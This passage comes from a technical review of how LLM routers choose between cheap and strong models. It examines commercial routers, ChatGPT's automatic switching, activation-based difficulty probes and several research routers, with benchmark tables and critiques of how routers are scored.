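LiteLLM also offers a trained alternative to its written rule. In *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2*, Lo explains that the trained router estimates each tier's chance of success and picks the cheapest tier with at least a 75% chance. The estimate combines the tier's overall record, its record on the same type of request (such as code, writing or factual lookup) and its record on similar requests. When there are few similar requests, the broader averages count for more.

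This design predicts success from the type of request and its resemblance to earlier ones, rather than scoring how complex a prompt looks. It can therefore still treat easy and hard questions of the same type alike. It replaces written assumptions about code and length with measured averages.

Lo compared the two versions on 21 command-line tasks. The trained version solved 14 for $9.78, and the written rule solved 11 for $14.06. The written rule sent 16% of its calls to Opus, which accounted for 55% of its spending, while the trained version never used Opus. The calls to Opus seem to have wasted money on these tasks. Lo cautions that this was a single run and that the written rule had solved 12 or 13 tasks in two earlier runs, so the difference in tasks solved could be chance.

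vLLM Semantic Router combines a written rule with a learned one. The operator defines the categories, and the rule that each category goes to its best model is explicit. A fine-tuned version of the encoder ModernBERT then decides which category a query belongs to, and no one has written down which words or layouts it relies on. Topic is therefore an intended signal in this router. The open question is how reliably it recognizes the topic, since *RouterArena* found that rewording a query often changed its choice.

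Microsoft's *About Model Router* describes a trained model that picks among 18 models from five developers, with settings for balance, cost or quality. It does not say which prompt features affect the choice. Customers of a router like this have to rely on outside tests, and the audit shows only that this router's choices depended somewhat on the source and slightly on difficulty.

### The router in ChatGPT

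OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it reached more people than any other router. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, it based this choice on the type and complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit signs of what the user wanted, such as the words "think hard". It also learned from users' behavior. OpenAI did not disclose the router's design or training data.

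The phrase "think hard" is a surface cue but not a shortcut in the usual sense. A user who writes it is asking for the reasoning model, so it is a good reason to escalate a query on any topic. "Complexity" is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't say in its description how the router measured it. OpenAI could have meant anything from the difficulty of the task to the presence of technical words.

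OpenAI has since withdrawn most of this automatic switching. It ended the switching for users of the free and Go plans "to maximize choice", according to a note from December 11, 2025, quoted by Gizmodo. In March 2026 OpenAI moved the automatic option into a settings menu. The Decoder reported that many users had found the system opaque at launch.

Paying users kept a version of automatic switching for several more months. While GPT-5.5 was the main model, the fast mode, Instant, could still pass more complex tasks to the reasoning mode, Thinking. Administrators of company accounts could redirect the reasoning requests to a smaller model. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.

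Most ChatGPT users now decide for themselves when a question needs more thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells them to pick a thinking level from a menu, although Business accounts still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically. None of these notices gives routing errors as the reason for the change, so the withdrawal of automatic routing is not evidence that the router relied on shortcuts.

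## Attempts to make routers respond to difficulty

None of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues audited followed query difficulty closely. The cause may be the routers' design, or prompts may hold little information about difficulty beyond their topic and appearance. Researchers have looked for more information by giving routers richer descriptions of the prompt, such as the internal state of a large language model that has just processed it. A fair test of these routers has to compare queries from the same source, so that recognising the source doesn't help the router.

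### Probing a model before it answers

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, a stage that engineers call prefill. Each layer of the model computes a list of activations for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier text but not on later text, so only the last token's can reflect the entire prompt. The simplest routing probe predicts success from these numbers by computing

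P(correct answer) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the last token's list of activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on prompts that models have already answered. The probed model never has to write an answer, so the router pays only for reading the prompt.

A model that could attempt the task might represent a question's difficulty in a way that a small text encoder can't. But a probe on the model's activations could also score well by measuring length and layout, since the Rice researchers recovered most of their 128 surface counts from language models' embeddings. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, probes predicted success better than question length or word frequencies did, so activations seem to contain more than those two cues.

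Wang and colleagues ran their prompts through Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and tried five ways of turning its last-token activations into a difficulty score:

- Linear probe: a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts the share of models that fail.
- Difference of means: for each model, the direction that separates the average activations of queries it answered from those of queries it failed. A new query's score depends on how far it lies along these directions.
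- RankNet: a weighted sum trained on pairs of questions whose failure rates differ by at least 0.3, with the aim of scoring the harder one higher.
- PCA logistic: a separate classifier for each model, which compresses one layer's activations to 100 numbers and predicts whether that model will be right. The score averages these predictions.
- SharedTrunkNet: one neural network that takes all the compressed lists together and predicts every model's result at once.

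The table gives gamma between predicted and true difficulty. For the unseen categories, a separate probe was tested on each of the eight categories after being trained on the other seven.

| Method | Familiar categories, overall | Familiar, within source | Unseen categories, overall | Unseen, within source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
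| RankNet | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PCA logistic | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

On familiar categories, SharedTrunkNet gave the harder query a higher score in about 80% of all counted pairs and in about 70% of those where both queries came from the same source. On unseen categories, these shares fell to 56% and 64%. The overall share lost most of its margin above the 50% expected by chance, while the same-source share lost much less.

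Wang and colleagues conclude that a probe trained on a source mainly learns how hard that source is on average. A probe trained without mathematics might correctly rank one competition problem as harder than another, yet rate both as easier than a trivia question that nearly every model can answer. The effect is clearest for difference of means, whose overall gamma dropped from 0.41 to below zero while its gamma within sources barely changed.

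Part of the overall drop may come from the test itself. The eight probes did not share a scale, so a score of 0.4 from one could mean the same as 0.6 from another, which distorts comparisons between categories. This mismatch can't affect comparisons within a source, because a single probe scored all of that source's queries. RankNet is also an exception to the pattern, with the best overall figure on unseen categories but one of the worst within sources.

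Increasing the training data tenfold did not raise SharedTrunkNet's within-source figure on unseen categories. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit is how well difficulty can be judged from the query alone, rather than their method or data. The evidence for this is thin, because the increase was only from about 250 queries to the full set of 2,508, and they did not fine-tune the 27-billion-parameter model.

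Comparing queries from the same source doesn't remove every surface cue either. Longer problems can be harder within a single benchmark, as they were to some extent in the competition mathematics. Wang and colleagues don't compare their probes with a rule based on length, so length could still account for some of the 0.28.

### Activations compared with text alone

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) tested SharedTrunkNet, developed by a group at NVIDIA, against routers that receive only the text. They searched more than 1,300 configurations of these text-only routers, which used text embeddings, nearest neighbours and surface measures such as readability, vocabulary and compressibility. Their main comparison uses the best version of each type of router.

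They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a query a model answers correctly gets a higher score than one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. The gains below are for a router that ignores cost, in percentage points over the best single model.

| Models available | AUC, activations | AUC, best text-only router | Accuracy gain, activations | Accuracy gain, best text-only router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
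| 11 frontier models | 0.856 | 0.804 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 20 small models | 0.826 | 0.760 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 9 models of mixed size | 0.882 | 0.807 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Activations gave better predictions than text alone on every roster, at little cost. On the frontier roster, running the prompt through the extra model added 0.76% to the bill. However, better predictions did not always improve routing. On the mixed roster, the AUC was far higher than with text alone, but the routing gain was almost the same.

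One reason is that a router can raise its AUC by identifying queries that are easy or hard for every model. All nine models on the mixed roster answered the same 52.5% of queries correctly, and all nine failed another 12.8%. Identifying these queries doesn't help the router choose a better model, because the choice matters only for the remaining third.

The probes seem to measure mostly this shared difficulty. Varshney and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B's activations often predicted other models' failures better than those models' own activations did. For gpt-oss-20b on the mixed roster, the AUC was 0.886 with Qwen's activations and 0.826 with its own. They attribute this to the geometry of Qwen's activations, which separate right from wrong answers more cleanly. Whatever the cause, a signal that can be read from another model's activations is unlikely to be private self-knowledge. Such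 a signal is useful for routing to closed models, whose own activations are unavailable, but routing also requires predicting where models differ.

The frontier and small-model rosters mix many benchmarks, and the test queries came from the same benchmarks as the training queries. Varshney and colleagues do not compare their router with a rule that picks the best model for each benchmark, so much of the 10.9-point gain could come from recognizing which benchmark a query belongs to. The gain also seems to conflict with the Rice result that larger language-model encoders barely improved routing, but the two groups used different benchmarks, layers and classifiers, any of which could explain the difference.

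Their tests on unfamiliar questions are more informative. In one, they trained the routers on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested them on humanities and social science. SharedTrunkNet had the highest accuracy of the six, 88.15%, which was 0.74 points below its accuracy with the full training set. They call this the smallest drop of any router, but their table lists two text-only routers that dropped about 0.4 points.

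A harder test excluded Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and used only its questions for evaluation. Because all the test questions came from one benchmark, recognizing the source couldn't help a router predict which ones a model would get right. The AUC was 0.637 for SharedTrunkNet and between 0.541 and 0.554 for the text-only routers, so activations carried some information about a model's success on these questions and text embeddings carried almost none. However, the exam covers many subjects, so topic could still account for part of the signal.

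By this measure, the probe orders about 64% of pairs correctly, the same share as SharedTrunkNet within unseen sources in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Although the two measures differ in detail, both suggest a real but weak signal.

It did not obviously improve routing on the exam. SharedTrunkNet picked a model that answered correctly for 32.90% of the questions, down from 44.33% when its training data had included the exam. GraphRouter, a text-only router with an AUC of 0.548, also scored 32.90%. Both routers may have settled on the same model, since their scores match to two decimals on 1,225 questions.

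### Named concepts

If a router can't extract difficulty reliably from an embedding, its builders can at least find out how much that failure harms its routing. *Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible for a router that handles programming questions. One network turns the prompt's embedding into named concepts, including the programming language, the software libraries involved and the difficulty. A second network picks a model from these concepts alone. Anyone can therefore change one concept, keep the rest fixed and see how the choice of model changes.

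The difficulty concept consists of three numbers: the share of all 16 models that fail the query, and the separate shares for reasoning and non-reasoning models. With predicted concepts and no penalty for cost, the router was right on 62.3% of test queries. Replacing the predicted difficulty with the true values raised accuracy to 66.3%. The gain was between 3.0 and 4.1 points across the three cost settings tested. Supplying the true programming language or libraries changed almost nothing, although the first network had made mistakes on those too.

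So poor predictions of difficulty were this router's main weakness. Better predictions could add at most those four points, because the true values come from the same answers the router has to predict. If the label shows that every non-reasoning model failed and most reasoning models succeeded, the second network needs almost no other information.

Štorek and colleagues also tried replacing the difficulty figures for code generation with standard measures of program complexity, such as the number of lines and branches, but this did not help. The researchers explain that the hard problems in their data require several complicated library calls in a row, which such measures miss.

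The researchers did not check the router within individual sources or on an unseen benchmark. The ordinary test may also be easier than it looks, because its 11,890 computer science questions are 410 questions in 29 languages, and many of its code-repair tasks are different failed attempts at the same problem. Unless the researchers kept related versions together when they split the data, the training set could contain test questions in another language.

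### Written descriptions of difficulty

*VDAR-Router* replaces the query with a description of what answering it requires. A language model writes this short description, which covers seven abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge retrieval. The router embeds the description, finds the 30 training queries with the most similar descriptions, and picks the model that best balanced performance and cost on those queries. In principle, this lets the router treat two sums with different wording as similar, and distinguish a request for a personal web page from a request for an elaborate site.

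Searching by analysis worked better than searching by the query's own text. On a score weighted 0.8 for performance and 0.2 for cost, the router reached 48.6 on RouterBench when it searched by analysis and 42.4 when it searched by query. On LLMRouterBench, it reached 42.6 and 40.0. Searching by analysis also retrieved queries closer in difficulty to the new query, as estimated with the Rasch model.

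It is less clear that the analyses measure difficulty. In the paper's worked example, the summarised analysis of a problem about sums lists "central binomial coefficients", "generating functions" and similar terms, which are in effect more specific topic keywords. An analyst with 2 billion parameters scored 47.3 on RouterBench, almost as well as one with 31 billion. A model that small could probably name the techniques a problem needs, but it is less likely to be able to predict which problems larger models will fail.

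The test queries for *VDAR-Router* came from the same distribution as the training queries, and the study did not check the results within each source. Some of the improvement in difficulty matching could therefore come from retrieving more queries from the right benchmark. The router is also slow, averaging 1.46 seconds per query, nearly all of which it spends writing the analysis.

### Capability scores

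Massa and Cristofanilli's router, *Brick*, combines a difficulty estimate with scores for six abilities. One classifier estimates how much a query depends on each ability, and another labels the query easy, medium or hard. The router compares these demands with each model's past success rates. It penalises a model heavily for falling short of what the query needs and lightly for exceeding it, then adds a penalty for price. Massa and Cristofanilli list contact addresses at the companies regolo.ai and seeweb.it, and the router has handled live requests, so the reported results are the developers' own.

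At its highest quality setting, *Brick* answered 76.98% of 5,504 queries correctly. Always using Kimi 2.6, the best single model, gave 75.02% and cost 39% more. The difficulty label probably contributed little to this result. The classifier that assigns the label was right 72.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 score, which counts all three labels equally, was only 0.425, so it must do badly on at least one of the less common labels.

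Routing by topic could explain all of *Brick*'s improvement in accuracy. Kimi refused to answer about half of the 802 world-knowledge questions and got 34% right, while the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash got 49% right. At these rates, sending all of those questions to DeepSeek and everything else to Kimi would add roughly 116 correct answers, compared with the 108 that *Brick* added.

Massa and Cristofanilli estimated the models' success rates on four fifths of the dataset and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. They had chosen the router's other settings using the same dataset, and they say a test on outside data is still needed. They did not check whether the router separates hard from easy queries within a source.

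### Adding easy examples to technical subjects

Wang and colleagues' account of how routers learn to escalate all mathematics suggests a simple remedy, which they do not test. If the mathematics in a training set is mostly hard, builders could add easy problems until the topic no longer predicts the label.

In the earlier example of 1,000 mathematics and 1,000 writing queries, the builder would have to add 5,000 easy mathematics queries to bring the share that need the strong model down from 60% to the 10% for writing. Topic would then not help predict the label, so a router could improve only by distinguishing between queries within a topic.

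The remedy stops rewarding the router for using a bad cue but doesn't give it a better one. A router that can't tell easy mathematics from hard would give all of it a score of 0.1 and send it to the weak model. If 60% of the mathematics in live traffic needs the strong model, that would be a worse mistake than the original. The router might also learn to recognise the source of the added questions, since school word problems and competition problems look different. Testing it on easy and hard questions from the same source would show whether it had learned difficulty or just a narrower topic.

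### Scoring routers differently

A router that did learn difficulty might still get no credit for it, because the usual score of cost and accuracy rewards other behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore propose three changes:

- Judge a difficulty predictor by its average gamma within each source. A predictor that gives every query from a benchmark the same score then gets no credit.
- Charge every answer at its model's average cost, so that a router gains nothing by escalating queries with short answers.
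- Divide the test queries into a hard band, which at least half of the models fail, and an easy band. On the hard band, measure only the share of queries that the router escalates. On the easy band, measure accuracy and cost.

The hard band holds 26.2% of the queries in the data. A random router escalates the same share of the easy and hard bands, so a router that responds to difficulty should escalate a larger share of the hard band than of the easy band.

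The third change, which they treat as optional, builds their view about hopeless queries into the score. It also leaves out most of the cost. A router with perfect knowledge of difficulty that escalates 10% of the easy band must already have escalated the whole hard band, so it sends 33.6% of all traffic to the strong model. A random router with the same easy-band cost sends 10%. The chart would show both at the same cost, although the first router's operator would pay for more than three times as many strong-model calls.

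The within-source measure has no such problem, and researchers could adopt it by itself. It still measures difficulty rather than escalation gain.

### A router that tracks difficulty without gaining accuracy

Wang and colleagues built a router to show that the faults they describe are avoidable. It uses SharedTrunkNet to predict difficulty from the activations of Qwen3.5-27B. It sends queries with predicted difficulty above a threshold to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

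With probes that were not trained on the query's category, gamma between difficulty and the ability of the chosen model was between 0.20 and 0.40, depending on the budget. The best commercial setting reached 0.18. Within sources, gamma was between 0.29 and 0.53 for the router and at most 0.21 for the commercial routers. With probes trained on every category, the router's overall gamma rose to between 0.74 and 0.81.

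The router still relied on the source. With familiar categories, its adjusted mutual information was between 0.46 and 0.56, well above what a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty would produce.

Better tracking did not produce more correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of random routing in percent, then each router's difference from it in percentage points, using the actual cost of every answer.

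| Weak model | Budget per thousand queries | Random routing | Probe, familiar categories | Probe, unseen categories | Perfect knowledge of difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $10 | 81.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $20 | 81.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $40 | 81.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $10 | 57.4 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
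| gpt-oss-20b | $20 | 59.3 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $40 | 63.2 | −4.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 |

With Flash as the weak model, routing can gain very little. Every difference is within noise, including the one for perfect knowledge of difficulty, so the probe isn't the problem. Raising the random router's budget from $10 to $40 adds only two or three correct answers among 800 queries. On the hard band, Opus 5 led Flash by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. Even if that lead is real, escalating the whole hard band would add only about 15 correct answers.

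Opus 5 is far more accurate than gpt-oss-20b, so routing between them could improve accuracy a lot. Yet the routers did worse than random, and the one with perfect difficulty information did worst of all. The probe for unseen categories, which tracks difficulty least well, fell short of random by the smallest margin. As in the band experiment, sending the hardest queries to Opus 5 was a poor use of the budget, and routers that identify those queries more reliably waste more of the budget on them.

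The revised score reverses this result. Difficulty-based routing from gpt-oss-20b to Opus 5 beat random routing at most budgets on the easy band, with average costs. The harder queries in that band are often ones that gpt-oss-20b fails and Opus 5 can answer, so the gain from escalation rises with difficulty there.

With Flash, the new score also helped the router escalate a larger share of the hard band. For familiar categories, this share was above random at almost every budget. For unseen categories, the difference was clear only from $42 to $73 and from $121 to $139 per thousand queries, so an operator with new kinds of traffic could not count on it. Wang and colleagues expect the task to get harder as cheap models improve, because the remaining failures will be more difficult to predict from the query.

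### Reading the start of an answer

If the prompt holds only a weak signal of difficulty, a router could wait for the beginning of a model's answer before deciding. Lu and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. An opening paragraph might show that the model has misread the question or chosen a method that won't work.

A system that does this is no longer a query router in the strict sense, and it comes close to a cascade. The difference is that it can stop the weak model early. If it escalates a share e of queries after reading a fraction f of the weak model's answer, the wasted spending per query is

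e · f · (cost of a full weak-model answer)

Flash costs about $6 per thousand queries and Opus 5 about $150. A router that read the first fifth of every Flash answer and escalated 20% of queries to Opus 5 would waste about $0.24 per thousand queries on discarded Flash openings, compared with $30 for the escalated calls. A router that read the start of both models' answers would spend $24 per thousand on discarded Opus 5 openings alone, four times the cost of using Flash for everything.

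The router wastes more money on rejected answers when the models are closer in price and when it rejects more often. Massa and Cristofanilli measured this waste in FrugalGPT, a cascade that judges full answers. FrugalGPT rejected the cheapest model's answer on about two thirds of queries, and the rejected answers added 47% to its bill.

Even with access to full answers, FrugalGPT did not make especially good decisions. It reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for always using DeepSeek V4 Flash at about the same price, not counting the answers FrugalGPT rejected. Massa and Cristofanilli used a public version not trained on their data, so a tuned one might do better. A partial answer gives a router less information than a complete one.

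Reading a fifth of the cheapest model's output would also delay a typical escalated query by about four seconds, since the model took a median of 21 seconds to answer in the same tests. In an AI agent that calls a model at every step, this delay would recur each time the router escalated.
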